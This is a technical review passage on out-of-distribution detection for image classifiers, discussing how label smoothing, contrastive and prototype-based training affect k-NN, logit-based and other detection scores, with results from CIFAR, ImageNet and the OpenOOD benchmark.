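Bahri and colleagues show that smoothing contracts ID embeddings more than OOD ones and often improves detection, but they don't show that the contraction causes the improvement. They plotted the distances for two pairs of datasets, and detection improved on both. A stronger test would be to measure the contraction on all 31 pairs and check whether it was absent where smoothing didn't help, as with CIFAR-10 against house numbers.

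Other ways of tightening clusters give conflicting evidence. In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) trained two networks on ImageNet-100, each with two extra layers before the output. They fixed the weights of those layers in an evenly spaced arrangement in one network and left them trainable in the other. The network with fixed weights had tighter clusters and a lower average FPR95 (65.1%, compared with 74.0%). However, it also classified familiar images more accurately, and they scored both networks by energy rather than distance.

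Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, found the opposite with centre loss, which penalises the distance between an embedding and its class mean. On CIFAR-10, adding centre loss improved accuracy but lowered the average AUROC from 94.8% to 93.7%. Ray suggests that very tight clusters distort the covariance that the Mahalanobis score uses. That explanation would not apply to the k-NN radius, which uses no covariance. The difference is also small, and one of the three OOD test sets consisted of house numbers, a kind of image the detector had seen some of in training.

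Tight clusters therefore do not guarantee better detection, and the large gains from smoothing may be specific to small networks. *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Xiong, Xu and Yao, 2025) tested smoothing on a ResNet-18 trained on 200 ImageNet classes. Smoothing changed the AUROC of a k-NN score by no more than about one point, but it clearly harmed scores based on the logits.

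## When label smoothing makes detection worse

Lee and Cheon (2020) found in *Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks* that label smoothing made OOD detection worse. Bahri and colleagues later found that it improved k-NN distance as an OOD score. Both results can be right if the effect depends on the score. Lee and Cheon probably scored inputs by softmax confidence, which comes from the logits, while Bahri and colleagues measured distances between embeddings.

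### Outlier exposure on the wrong inputs

Lee and Cheon trained WideResNets on house numbers (SVHN), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with different values of $\alpha$, and tested them on OOD digits, clothing, scenes and other photographs. Label smoothing lowered the AUROC at every $\alpha$ they tested, and larger values lowered it more. They do not name their detection score, but they followed the published code for outlier exposure, a method whose image results used MSP.

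Tuning $\alpha$ for accuracy and calibration would not reveal that label smoothing harms detection. At the $\alpha$ where confidence best matched accuracy, the smoothed classifiers were more accurate than those trained with hard labels, but their AUROC was already lower. Above that $\alpha$, AUROC dropped steeply for SVHN and CIFAR-10.

Lee and Cheon's explanation starts from the loss, which one can write as

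$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LS}} = (1-\alpha)\,H(y,p) + \alpha\,H(\mathcal{U},p)$$

where $H(y,p)$ is the cross-entropy with the hard label and $H(\mathcal{U},p)$ is the cross-entropy with the uniform distribution. Outlier exposure applies this second term to outliers. Label smoothing applies it to the training images themselves, so the network learns to be slightly unsure about the very inputs it should recognise.

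The gradient of the uniform term with respect to the logit $f_k$ is $p_k - 1/K$. It is positive for probable classes and negative for improbable ones, so each training step brings the logits closer together. *AOE* (2026) proves this for outlier exposure and calls the effect over-softening. In label smoothing, the hard-label term pushes the logits apart, and the two terms balance when the correct class's probability reaches its smoothed target, which is 0.91 for $\alpha = 0.1$ and ten classes.

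This explanation is incomplete, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a network trained with hard labels gives a familiar image a confidence of 0.999 and an unfamiliar one 0.95. If smoothing lowers these to 0.91 and 0.80, MSP still ranks the two images correctly. The order reverses only if the unfamiliar image scores above 0.91. That can happen, since no term in the loss acts on unfamiliar images, but the explanation gives no reason to expect it often.

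### Soft labels from a teacher

Lee and Cheon also tested whether soft labels are harmful in general. In knowledge distillation, a student network learns partly from the output probabilities of a trained teacher. The loss has the same form as above, with the teacher's output $p_t$ in place of $\mathcal{U}$. Label smoothing is then equivalent to using a teacher whose output is uniform for every training image.

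The students detected OOD inputs about as well as their teachers did. When Lee and Cheon used outlier exposure to improve a teacher before distillation, its students improved too, although they trained only on ID images. With TinyImageNet as the teacher's outliers, the AUROC on handwritten digits was 84.3% for the teacher, 91.0% for a student of the same architecture and 93.3% for a DenseNet with half as many parameters. On the other four OOD datasets, both students were within 1.5 points of the teacher. Distillation also reversed the loss of accuracy that outlier exposure usually causes. On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure lowered accuracy from 76.6% to 75.6%, and the student reached 76.8%.

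The method still needs real outliers to train the teacher. Its most impressive result, almost perfect detection on every test set, came from a teacher exposed to MNIST and TinyImageNet, which were also two of the test sets. Lee and Cheon leave open how to produce equally good soft labels without such a teacher.

These results suggest that smoothing hurts detection because it treats all the wrong classes as equally likely. In distillation, by contrast, a teacher network might give a picture of a cat more probability of being a dog than a truck. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) compared several ways of training on ImageNet and found that both MSP and a k-NN score did best on a network trained by distillation. But that network was also over 80% accurate, so its soft labels may not fully explain the result.

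### Why smoothing holds back correct predictions most

Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, explain how smoothing can lower confidence unequally. They studied a related task, selective classification, in which a system refuses inputs it would probably misclassify.

With hard labels, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logit $f_k$ is $p_k - y_k$. With smoothed labels, the target is $(1-\alpha)y_k + \alpha/K$ instead of $y_k$. Subtracting one gradient from the other leaves

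$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{LS}}}{\partial f_k} - \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}}{\partial f_k} = \alpha\Big(y_k - \frac{1}{K}\Big)$$

For the largest logit, $y_k$ is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. Smoothing therefore adds $\alpha(1-1/K)$ to that logit's gradient when the prediction is right and $-\alpha/K$ when it is wrong. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and ten classes, these terms are 0.09 and −0.01. Because training moves against the gradient, the first term pushes the logit down and the second pushes it up slightly.

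For example, suppose the network is 95% confident about two training images but right about only one. For the right prediction, hard labels give the top logit a gradient of 0.95 − 1 = −0.05, which raises the logit further. Smoothed labels give 0.95 − 0.91 = 0.04, which lowers it. For the wrong prediction, smoothing only changes the gradient from 0.95 to 0.94. Smoothing therefore reduces confidence mainly in correct predictions.

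A network that fits its training set makes few mistakes there, so Xia and colleagues also state the result in terms of probabilities. For a prediction with probability $P_{\text{error}}$ of being wrong, smoothing adds $\alpha(1-P_{\text{error}}) - \alpha/K$ on average to the loss gradient with respect to the largest logit. Among inputs with the same confidence, it therefore pushes that logit down most for those most likely to be classified correctly.

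As expected, on held-out ImageNet images, a smoothed network's wrong predictions had larger top logits than its right ones at the same MSP, while with hard labels the two were about equal. Smoothing made errors harder to reject for a ResNet-50, a vision transformer and a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. To keep errors below 1% of the accepted ImageNet images, the smoothed networks had to reject nearly all images. The effect was weaker on small tabular datasets, perhaps because networks fit these more evenly.

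Unlike label smoothing, MaxSup, proposed by Zhou and colleagues, adds the same gradient to the largest logit, $\alpha(1-1/K)$, whether the prediction is right or wrong. On ImageNet, a small transformer was 74.2% accurate with hard labels, 75.9% with label smoothing and 76.1% with MaxSup. The gain in accuracy therefore doesn't depend on treating right and wrong predictions differently. Whether MaxSup also preserves OOD detection needs a separate test.

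### From misclassified inputs to unfamiliar ones

Xia and colleagues' explanation applies only partly to OOD inputs. An OOD input has no correct class and isn't used in training, so the formula gives it no push in either direction. But smoothing lowers the top logits of training images and, because the network applies the same weights to every input, those of similar images too. The top logits of an unfamiliar image may fall less, which would raise the network's confidence on it relative to familiar images. This indirect argument would explain what Lee and Cheon found, but it isn't a derivation.

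An experiment by Xia and colleagues comes close to testing the argument. They mixed 40,000 ImageNet photographs with 50,889 sketches of the same classes and accepted the 10% of images with the highest confidence. The table shows how many sketches they accepted when using a ResNet-50.

| Labels in training | Sketches accepted | Misclassified among them |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1,148 | 74 (6.4%) |
| Smoothed, α = 0.1 | 1,666 | 296 (17.8%) |
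| Smoothed, α = 0.2 | 2,280 | 549 (24.1%) |
| Smoothed, α = 0.3 | 2,362 | 647 (27.4%) |

The total number of accepted images was the same each time, so the sketches displaced photographs. Smoothing raised the model's confidence on unfamiliar-looking images relative to familiar ones. But the sketches differ from the training images only in style, so the experiment includes no new classes.

*Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also describes a more basic difference between the two tasks. The best rule for rejecting mistakes rejects an input when the probability of its most likely class is too low. The best rule for rejecting OOD inputs rejects an input when the density ratio $p(x\mid\text{in})/p(x\mid\text{out})$ is too low. Both rules reject an input that lies between two classes. An input far beyond one class, on the side away from the others, can still have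 a very likely class, and then only the density rule rejects it. Softmax confidence misses such inputs however the network is trained, so the account should apply best to OOD inputs that fall between classes.

Zhu and colleagues' measurements also show that success at either misclassification detection or OOD detection doesn't guarantee success at the other. On CIFAR-10, smoothing lowered a 110-layer ResNet's AUROC for separating right from wrong predictions from 90.1% to 81.4%. With hard labels, replacing MSP with the energy score also lowered it, to 84.7%, even though energy is often the better OOD detector. Xia and colleagues found that smoothing also made energy worse at rejecting mistakes, but they leave the effect of smoothing on OOD detection to future work.

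### Repairing the logits

Xia and colleagues recommend logit normalisation, a post-hoc method from earlier work, for rejecting mistakes with a smoothed network. It subtracts the mean logit $\bar f$ and divides the largest logit by the overall size of the logits:

$$S_{\text{norm}}(x) = -\frac{\max_k\,(f_k-\bar f)}{\big(\sum_k |f_k-\bar f|^{\,p}\big)^{1/p}}$$

The exponent $p$ is a whole number from 1 to 8. Xia and colleagues choose the value that makes the score best at rejecting mistakes on held-out ID images, so the method needs no OOD data.

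For example, suppose input A has ten logits, 6, 3 and eight of −1.125, while input B has 8, 5 and eight of −1.625. Both sets average zero, and the MSPs are nearly equal, at 0.947 for A and 0.952 for B. With $p = 2$, the normalised top logits are 0.81 for A and 0.76 for B, so normalisation ranks B as less certain. This order is better in a smoothed network, because a larger top logit at the same MSP is a sign of a mistake.

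Normalisation brought the smoothed networks close to those trained with hard labels. It did little for the hard-label networks, whose top logits gave no information about mistakes beyond what the MSP gave. It also didn't always work on smoothed networks. In one street scene, confidence stayed high across a large area that the network had mislabelled.

Normalising the logits could make OOD detection worse. Unfamiliar inputs often produce weak logits, which is part of what the energy score detects. Normalisation discards that information, since halving all the centred logits leaves the normalised score unchanged. An OOD input with weak logits in the same proportions as a familiar input's would therefore look just as certain. Zhou and colleagues add that normalisation addresses only overconfidence, not the compressed embeddings.

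### Do distance scores escape the damage?

Smoothing may harm distance scores less than logit-based scores. If an OOD input has a larger logit gap than the target set by smoothing, MSP gives it higher confidence than a typical training image, while a distance score counts the excess as a deviation like any other. Xiong and colleagues' ResNet-18 experiment is consistent with this, as smoothing harmed the logit-based scores and hardly changed the k-NN score. But the experiment did not show the gains that Bahri and colleagues measured on small networks.

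Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, compare training methods much more broadly. They ran 21 post-hoc detectors on each of 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but in different ways. The eight OOD datasets ranged from classes close to those of ImageNet to handwritten digits and artificial test images.

Krumpl and colleagues then divided the variation in AUROC among its sources. The type of OOD data accounted for 34%. The pairing of network and detector accounted for another 21%, which means that some detectors worked better with certain networks than you would expect from the average performance of each. The choice of network alone explained 10% and the choice of detector alone 7%. When they left out the near-OOD data, on which most detectors struggle, the pairing's share rose to about a third.

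Classification accuracy was a poor guide to detection. AUROC tended to rise with accuracy up to the level of the original ResNet-50, about 76%, and then declined slightly. Two networks trained with closely related recipes were both about 80.1% accurate, but their average AUROCs were 84.7% and 75.7%.

The next table compares four training recipes. MixUp blends pairs of images, and CutMix pastes part of one image into another. Both mix the labels in the same proportions as the images. TorchVision 2 combines MixUp, CutMix, label smoothing, stronger image distortions and weight averaging. The OOD data are photographs of plants.

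| Recipe | Accuracy (%) | FPR95, largest logit (%) | FPR95, ReAct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.2 | 30.6 | 16.8 |
| MixUp | 77.6 | 57.7 | 40.5 |
| CutMix | 78.6 | 70.9 | 58.5 |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9 | 77.5 | 88.6 |

ReAct was much better than the plain logit score with the original recipe but worse with TorchVision 2. ReAct clips unusually large activations, and the newer recipes change which activations are large. Krumpl and colleagues tuned ReAct again for each network, so an outdated setting doesn't explain the failure. In the TorchVision 2 network, the embeddings were much shorter and less varied, and the share of activations near zero was more than a hundred times higher.

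MixUp and CutMix caused much of the drop on their own, so label smoothing isn't responsible for all of it. Averaged over all detectors and OOD datasets, the AUROC was 84.1% with MixUp, 79.7% with CutMix and 74.3% with TorchVision 2. None of the 56 networks listed in the supplement adds only label smoothing to the original recipe, so the study can't isolate the effect of label smoothing.

However, MixUp and CutMix also soften the labels, and one result resembles what Xia and colleagues describe. With most training recipes, detectors separated OOD images more easily from correctly classified ImageNet images than from misclassified ones. This difference almost disappeared with MixUp or CutMix, as one would expect if training had limited the model's confidence in its correct predictions.

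Distance scores were more robust. Averaged over the networks, MSP separated OOD images from correctly classified images with an AUROC of 90.7%, but from misclassified ones with only 67.7%. A k-NN score reached 89.1% and 84.0%. GRAM, which compares statistics of the activations at several layers with those of the training data, scored 89.7% on both. GRAM averaged 1.7 points lower on the other networks than on the original one, and fDBD, which uses distances to the decision boundaries, averaged 2.2 points lower. Krumpl and colleagues found a similar pattern in four vision transformers.

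The division between logit and distance scores isn't perfect. GEN, which computes a form of entropy from the softmax probabilities, also lost little as accuracy rose above the original level. Whether a score assumes a particular level of confidence or activation may matter more. On these large networks, the evidence shows that distance scores suffer less from modern training, but not that they benefit from smoothing.

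### Choosing a score for a finished network

Anyone using an existing network should first check whether it was trained with label smoothing. According to Xia and colleagues, smoothing is so common on ImageNet that some papers don't mention it, and they had to look for it in the training code. The network's confidence on its own training images also gives a clue. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and 1,000 classes, the target for the true class is 0.9001, so the network's confidence on images it has learned well should be around 0.90 instead of close to 1.

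Energy or ReAct is a reasonable first choice for a network trained with hard labels and a plain recipe, since researchers developed most such detectors on networks of this kind. If training used label smoothing, MixUp or CutMix, a k-NN score on the last embedding, or GRAM, is the safer default. Krumpl and colleagues give similar advice and also recommend RMDS, a variant of the Mahalanobis score. Normalised logits can still be used for the separate task of rejecting predictions that are likely to be wrong.

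Either choice needs testing on real images that belong to none of the classes and resemble those the system will receive in use. With 200 such images and a larger number of ID images, an AUROC near 85% has a margin of error of at most about 5 points. That margin is small enough to detect a failure as large as ReAct's on TorchVision 2, but too large to choose between two detectors that differ by a point or two.

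## Training compact embeddings with prototypes and contrast

Label smoothing tightens the clusters of familiar embeddings only as a side effect. Other training losses directly encourage tight, well-separated clusters, usually for a detector that measures distance. As with label smoothing, the network may drop features that would distinguish a new class from a known one.

### Nearest neighbours on the unit sphere

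Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, applied the k-NN radius to much larger networks than Bahri and colleagues had used. Their detector takes only the embedding before the logits and first divides it by its own length:

$$\bar z(x) = \frac{z(x)}{\|z(x)\|}, \qquad S(x) = \|\bar z(x) - \bar z_{(k)}\|$$

Here $\bar z_{(k)}$ is the k-th nearest normalised training embedding. Normalisation places all embeddings on a sphere of radius one, so the distance between two of them depends only on the angle between them.

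Normalisation matters because familiar inputs tend to have longer embeddings than unfamiliar ones. Two familiar embeddings of length 10 that point 40° apart are at a distance of 6.8. An unfamiliar embedding of length 4 that points 60° away from a training embedding of length 6 is only 5.3 from it, so it looks more familiar. After normalisation to length 1, the distances are 0.68 and 1.00, so the unfamiliar embedding is correctly farther away. On ImageNet, normalising lowered the FPR95 by 61 points. Bahri and colleagues did not normalise, which may partly explain why house numbers looked so familiar to their CIFAR-10 classifier. Sun and colleagues got an AUROC of 95.5% on the same pair of datasets, though with a far larger network.

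They tried ten values of $k$ between 1 and 5,000 and chose 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. The best value depends on how many embeddings the detector stores. When it stored a random 1% of the ImageNet embeddings, the best $k$ fell proportionally, from 1,000 to 10.

Storing only 1% of the training embeddings is also the easiest way to save memory and time. The full ImageNet training set has about 1.2 million embeddings of 2,048 numbers each, which take up roughly 10 GB. With all of them stored, the network and the search together took 10.3 milliseconds per image, compared with 7.0 for MSP and 35.8 for the Mahalanobis score. With 1% stored, they took 7.0 milliseconds, and the FPR95 of the best network rose only from 38.5% to 39.2%.

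That network was trained with supervised contrastive learning (SupCon), which pulls together the embeddings of images from the same class in a batch and pushes apart those from different classes. The table gives average FPR95 in percent.

| Training | Score | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Energy | 38.0 | 58.4 |
| Cross-entropy | Mahalanobis | 37.9 | 87.4 |
| Cross-entropy | k-NN | 29.2 | 54.7 |
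| SupCon | Mahalanobis | 16.5 | 63.2 |
| SupCon | k-NN | 11.1 | 38.5 |

With ordinary training, k-NN's lead over energy on ImageNet comes entirely from textures, one of the four OOD datasets. On the other three, k-NN does worse, averaging 68.9% compared with 60.0% for energy (lower is better). Contrastive training helped far more than changing the detection score, but on CIFAR-10 it also ran for 500 epochs, compared with only 100 for ordinary training.

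### CIDER: one prototype per class

SupCon was designed for classification and has no term that spreads the classes as widely as possible. Ming, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, add one in their method, CIDER. Each class $c$ has a prototype $\mu_c$, a unit vector that follows a moving average of the class's embeddings. The compactness loss pulls each of the $N$ embeddings $z_i$, also of length one, towards the prototype of its own class $y_i$:

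$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{comp}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{z_i^\top\mu_{y_i}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z_i^\top\mu_j/\tau}}$$

The dispersion loss pushes the $K$ prototypes away from one another:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dis}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\Big(\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}e^{\mu_i^\top\mu_j/\tau}\Big)$$

The full loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dis}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{comp}}$, with $\lambda = 2$ and a temperature $\tau$ of 0.1.

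To illustrate the losses, suppose the prototypes for cats, dogs and trucks lie on a circle at 0°, 60° and 180°, and every training embedding is within 20° of its prototype. A fox shares features with cats and dogs, and its embedding lands halfway between their prototypes, at 30°. It is then 10° from the edge of either cluster, a distance of 0.17. The dispersion loss of this arrangement is 0.98. The loss is lowest, at −5, when the prototypes are 120° apart. If the fox still lands halfway between cats and dogs in that arrangement, it is 40° from the edge of either cluster, a distance of 0.68.

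The losses don't keep the fox in the middle, because training includes no foxes. If the network separates cats from dogs by ear shape and treats the fox's ears as a cat's, the fox may land at 10°, inside the cat cluster, where moving the dogs further away doesn't help.

The example also shows that the compactness loss barely pulls embeddings toward their prototypes once the classes are far apart. For a cat embedding 20° from its prototype, this loss is 0.16 in the crowded arrangement and about 0.000015 in the even one. Ming and colleagues' measurements on CIFAR-10 fit this. The average angle between an embedding and its prototype was 21.4° with CIDER and 22.1° with SupCon, so the clusters were hardly tighter. The angle between prototypes changed more, from 75.5° with SupCon to 87.5° with CIDER, out of a possible 96.4° for ten evenly spaced classes.

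On CIFAR-100, CIDER had an average FPR95 of 46.9%, compared with 60.2% for SupCon with the same k-NN score. The difference in average AUROC was smaller (87.7% for CIDER and 86.1% for SupCon), and on CIFAR-10 the two methods were almost equal. The 46.9% is slightly favourable because it comes from the moving-average setting that did best on the five test datasets. Detection performance changed little as $\lambda$ varied from 0.5 to 2 or $k$ from 10 to 500.

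Removing one loss at a time gave less even results. With the compactness loss alone, the AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 85.7%, and adding the dispersion loss raised it by two points. But the dispersion loss raised the AUROC on one collection of scenes, LSUN, from 85.8% to 96.3% and lowered it on another, Places365, from 79.6% to 73.4%. Accuracy hardly changed (75.2% and 75.4%), so it did not reflect either of these changes.

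### PALM: several prototypes per class

A single prototype is a poor summary of a varied class. Lu, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Mixture of Prototypes for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that CIDER left some CIFAR-100 images almost at right angles to the prototype of their own class. Their method, PALM, gives each class six prototypes. The probability of class $c$ becomes

$$P(c\mid z) = \frac{\sum_{m=1}^{6} w_m^c\, e^{z^\top\mu_m^c/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\sum_{m=1}^{6} w_m^j\, e^{z^\top\mu_m^j/\tau}}$$

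where the weight $w_m^c$ is larger for prototypes closer to the embedding. PALM keeps the five largest weights and sets the sixth to zero. A class of dogs can then form several small clusters, for instance by breed or pose, instead of one. A second loss keeps the prototypes of a class near one another and away from those of other classes.

On CIFAR-100, Lu and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 28.0% for PALM, 40.9% for CIDER and 32.0% for NPOS, which trains on sampled outliers. PALM's result used the Mahalanobis score. With k-NN, its FPR95 was 30.2%, still lower than the other two. On CIFAR-10, PALM's FPR95 was two points worse than CIDER's. The user has to choose the number of prototypes per class, and a class with little variety may not need six.

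### Prototypes arranged in a hierarchy

CIDER pushes cats as far from dogs as from trucks. Kasarla, van Spengler and Mettes (2025), in *Balanced Hyperbolic Embeddings Are Natural Out-of-Distribution Detectors*, keep related classes closer together by using a known hierarchy, such as the grouping of the CIFAR-100 classes into superclasses. They place the embeddings in a ball of radius one with the hyperbolic distance

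$$d(x,y) = \cosh^{-1}\Big(1 + \frac{2\|x-y\|^2}{(1-\|x\|^2)(1-\|y\|^2)}\Big)$$

This distance grows quickly towards the edge. Two points in perpendicular directions from the centre are 0.28 apart if both are 0.1 from the centre, and 5.2 apart if both are 0.9 from it. The ball therefore has room for a tree whose branches keep dividing as they move outwards.

The method first places a prototype for every class and superclass. One loss makes the distances between prototypes match the number of steps between them in the class hierarchy, and another keeps all prototypes at the same level equally far from the centre. Without the second loss, the prototypes of small branches move towards the centre, where the network tends to embed unfamiliar inputs. The prototypes then stay fixed while the network trains with cross-entropy, using the negative distance from an embedding to each class prototype as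 that class's logit. An embedding near the centre is about equally far from every class prototype, so its softmax output is nearly flat.

Kasarla and colleagues compared the three methods on CIFAR-100 with the same k-NN score.

| Method | FPR95, far-OOD (%) | AUROC, far-OOD (%) | AUROC, near-OOD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIDER | 43.2 | 86.2 | 75.4 |
| PALM | 38.3 | 87.8 | 79.0 |
| Hyperbolic | 35.8 | 89.5 | 78.5 |

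In a wider test of 13 scores, replacing an ordinary classifier with the hyperbolic one lowered the FPR95 for every score but raised the near-OOD AUROC for only eight. An ordinary classifier achieved the highest near-OOD AUROC, 79.1%.

A harder test used half of the CIFAR-100 classes for training and the other half as OOD data, so many OOD classes were closely related to training classes. Over five such splits, hyperbolic embeddings averaged an AUROC of 82.6%, compared with 77.8% for an ordinary classifier. The test did not include CIDER or PALM. The ordinary classifier also had no access to the hierarchy, so the gain may come as much from that extra information as from the geometry.

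The results also depend heavily on the curvature, which sets how quickly distances grow. At the chosen value of 1, the FPR95 with MSP was 49.5%. At the four other values tested, from 0.5 to 2, it was between 73% and 85%, worse than an ordinary classifier's 58.2%. Kasarla and colleagues compared these values on the test datasets themselves.

### Do compact classes lose useful features?

Compact classes leave more of the embedding space empty, so an unfamiliar input has more room to fall outside them. But a loss that pulls all dogs towards one point penalises the network for encoding how dogs differ, such as in coat, size or muzzle shape. A wolf differs from dogs in these same features, so if the embedding omits them, the wolf falls among the dogs. Spacing classes evenly could also make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect, because it discourages the network from encoding what related classes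 have in common.

If this happens, compact training should improve far-OOD detection and harm near-OOD detection. Lu and colleagues give AUROCs on the OpenOOD benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, in percent:

| Method | CIFAR-10, near / far | CIFAR-100, near / far |
|---|---|---|
| MSP, ordinary training | 88.0 / 90.7 | 80.3 / 77.8 |
| k-NN, ordinary training | 90.6 / 93.0 | 80.2 / 82.4 |
| CIDER | 90.7 / 94.7 | 73.1 / 80.5 |
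| PALM | 93.0 / 98.1 | 76.9 / 93.0 |

PALM's results on CIFAR-100 fit the prediction. It scored over 10 points higher than plain k-NN on far-OOD data and 3 points lower on near-OOD data. CIDER lost 7 points on near-OOD data and gained nothing on far-OOD data. PALM's smaller loss is also expected, since its extra prototypes let a class keep some of its variety. Neither method lost anything on CIFAR-10, perhaps because most new objects fit in the space between its ten broad classes but are more likely to resemble one of CIFAR-100's hundred narrow ones.

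The evidence for a drop in near-OOD detection is stronger for CIDER than for PALM. In Kasarla and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-100, ordinary k-NN had a near-OOD AUROC of 78.5%. CIDER was again behind, by 3 points, but PALM was slightly ahead. A separate test by Lu and colleagues also seems to favour PALM on near-OOD data, with an average AUROC of 81.8% against 72.3% for MSP. But PALM's best result, 95.0%, was on resized ImageNet photographs, and resizing can leave traces that a detector picks up. With CIFAR-10 images as the OOD data, MSP had the highest AUROC of the six methods (76.3%), and PALM (72.3%) was ahead of only the energy score (70.5%).

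Comparisons between layers also conflict. Harun and colleagues measured how tightly each layer of a network trained on ImageNet-100 clustered its classes. Tighter layers were better at detecting OOD inputs (a correlation of 0.77) but worse as a basis for learning new classes (−0.60). The tighter layers had therefore lost features without harming detection on the datasets used. Sun and colleagues found the reverse in their contrastive network, where the loss acts on a small extra layer of 128 units. The embedding before that layer detected OOD inputs better on every dataset. They suggest that this embedding preserves more information, but it also has 16 times as many dimensions.

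None of these experiments varies compactness while holding the rest of the training fixed, so they can't show that lost features caused the drop on CIFAR-100. CIDER's clusters were hardly tighter than SupCon's on CIFAR-10, so the even spacing of CIDER's clusters is another possible cause.

Accuracy and far-OOD detection can both improve while this loss happens, so measuring them won't reveal it. A better check is to hold back a few classes that are similar to classes in the training set, train once with the compact loss and once with ordinary cross-entropy, and compare how well the same score detects the held-back classes.

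If the compact network does worse, a probe can help to find out why. Harun and colleagues freeze the network and train a small classifier on its embeddings to recognise classes that were absent from the original training. If such a probe separates wolves from dogs well on the ordinary network but poorly on the compact one, the distinguishing features are missing from the compact embedding or too faint to use, and no distance score on that layer will recover them. If the probe does equally well on both, the information is still there and a different score may detect the wolves. However, the probe is trained on labelled wolves, so it can pick out a faint feature that has almost no effect on the k-NN radius.

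Where features have gone missing, an earlier layer may still hold them. Harun and colleagues design for this by adding layers that collapse the classes for detection, while a penalty keeps the embeddings before them spread out:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\min_{i\neq n}\|\bar z_n - \bar z_i\|$$

An embedding whose nearest neighbour in the batch is 0.5 away adds 0.7 to the sum, and one whose neighbour is 0.05 away adds 3.0. Embeddings from the earlier layer are used to learn new classes, and the collapsed embeddings from the later layer are used for detection. For near-OOD inputs, it would be worth running the detector on both, since a wolf image whose embedding has merged with those of dogs in the later layer may still be separate from them in the earlier one.

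## Building a test that measures detection

The same method can score very differently in different papers, as NPOS did on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 papers from the main conferences and found no consistent pattern in how researchers paired datasets. A shared benchmark fixes these choices in advance, but it can still give misleading results if the images or rules are badly chosen.

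### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark needs an ID set, split into images for training, tuning and testing, and several OOD sets that share no classes with it. Most detectors have settings, such as $k$ in the k-NN radius, and choosing them usually requires some OOD images, which must be separate from those in the final test. If the benchmark also covers outlier exposure, it needs a third group of OOD images for training.

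OpenOOD v1.5, the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, arranges four tests in this way.

| ID set | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | Outliers for training | Outliers for tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | digits, house numbers, textures, scenes | 597 ImageNet classes | 20 TinyImageNet classes |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | the same four | the same | the same |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, textures, OpenImage-O | the other 800 ImageNet classes | part of OpenImage-O |
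| ImageNet | SSB-hard, NINCO | the same three | none | part of OpenImage-O |

ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet that takes less compute to train on. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 classes of ImageNet-21K, the much larger collection that contains the usual 1,000 ImageNet classes. The iNaturalist images show plants, and OpenImage-O contains varied photographs that human labellers judged to be OOD.

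The main rule is that the outliers for training and tuning share no classes with the test outliers. To follow it, Zhang and colleagues started with the 800 ImageNet classes not in TinyImageNet and dropped 203 related to CIFAR classes. They provided no training outliers for the full ImageNet test because they could hardly find any that didn't overlap with the test sets. For each post-hoc detector, they picked the setting with the best AUROC on the tuning images. They trained every network three times, except on the full ImageNet.

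### What OpenOOD v1.5 found

The table gives AUROCs, in percent, for four of the roughly 40 methods, with near-OOD before far-OOD. ASH is a post-hoc detector that removes most of the activations in a late layer and simplifies the rest. RotPred trains the network to predict how far an image has been rotated as well as its class.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0 / 90.7 | 80.3 / 77.8 | 76.0 / 85.2 |
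| ASH | 75.3 / 78.5 | 78.2 / 80.6 | 78.2 / 95.7 |
| RotPred | 92.7 / 96.6 | 76.4 / 88.4 | 76.5 / 90.0 |
| Outlier exposure | 94.8 / 96.0 | 88.3 / 81.4 | – |

No method performed best on every benchmark. Methods that change training gave the best results on CIFAR-10, while post-hoc scores on an ordinary network did best on ImageNet. ASH did much worse than MSP on CIFAR-10 but much better on ImageNet far-OOD data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the more complicated training methods may need larger models or longer training to work on ImageNet.

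The benchmark also independently tests methods that sample outliers as embeddings. On ImageNet-200, VOS had AUROCs of 82.5% on near-OOD data and 91.0% on far-OOD data. The energy score on a network trained without outliers had 82.5% and 90.9%, so the virtual outliers added almost nothing. Compared with k-NN on an ordinarily trained network, NPOS was 1.3 points better on far-OOD data and 2.2 points worse on near-OOD data. Zhang and colleagues didn't have the computing power to run VOS or NPOS on the full ImageNet.

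A further test included corrupted and restyled photographs of ImageNet classes among the in-distribution images. Most detectors' near-OOD AUROC fell by more than 10 points, and MSP's fell from 76.0% to 60.8%.

OpenOOD has no full successor yet. GitPedia's *OpenOOD*, a June 2026 copy of the project's page, still lists v1.5, from June 2023, as the latest release. The maintainers have since added newer detectors, including PALM, and another set of altered ID photographs. *OpenHAIV* (2025) mentions OpenOOD-VLM, an extension for detectors built on models like CLIP.

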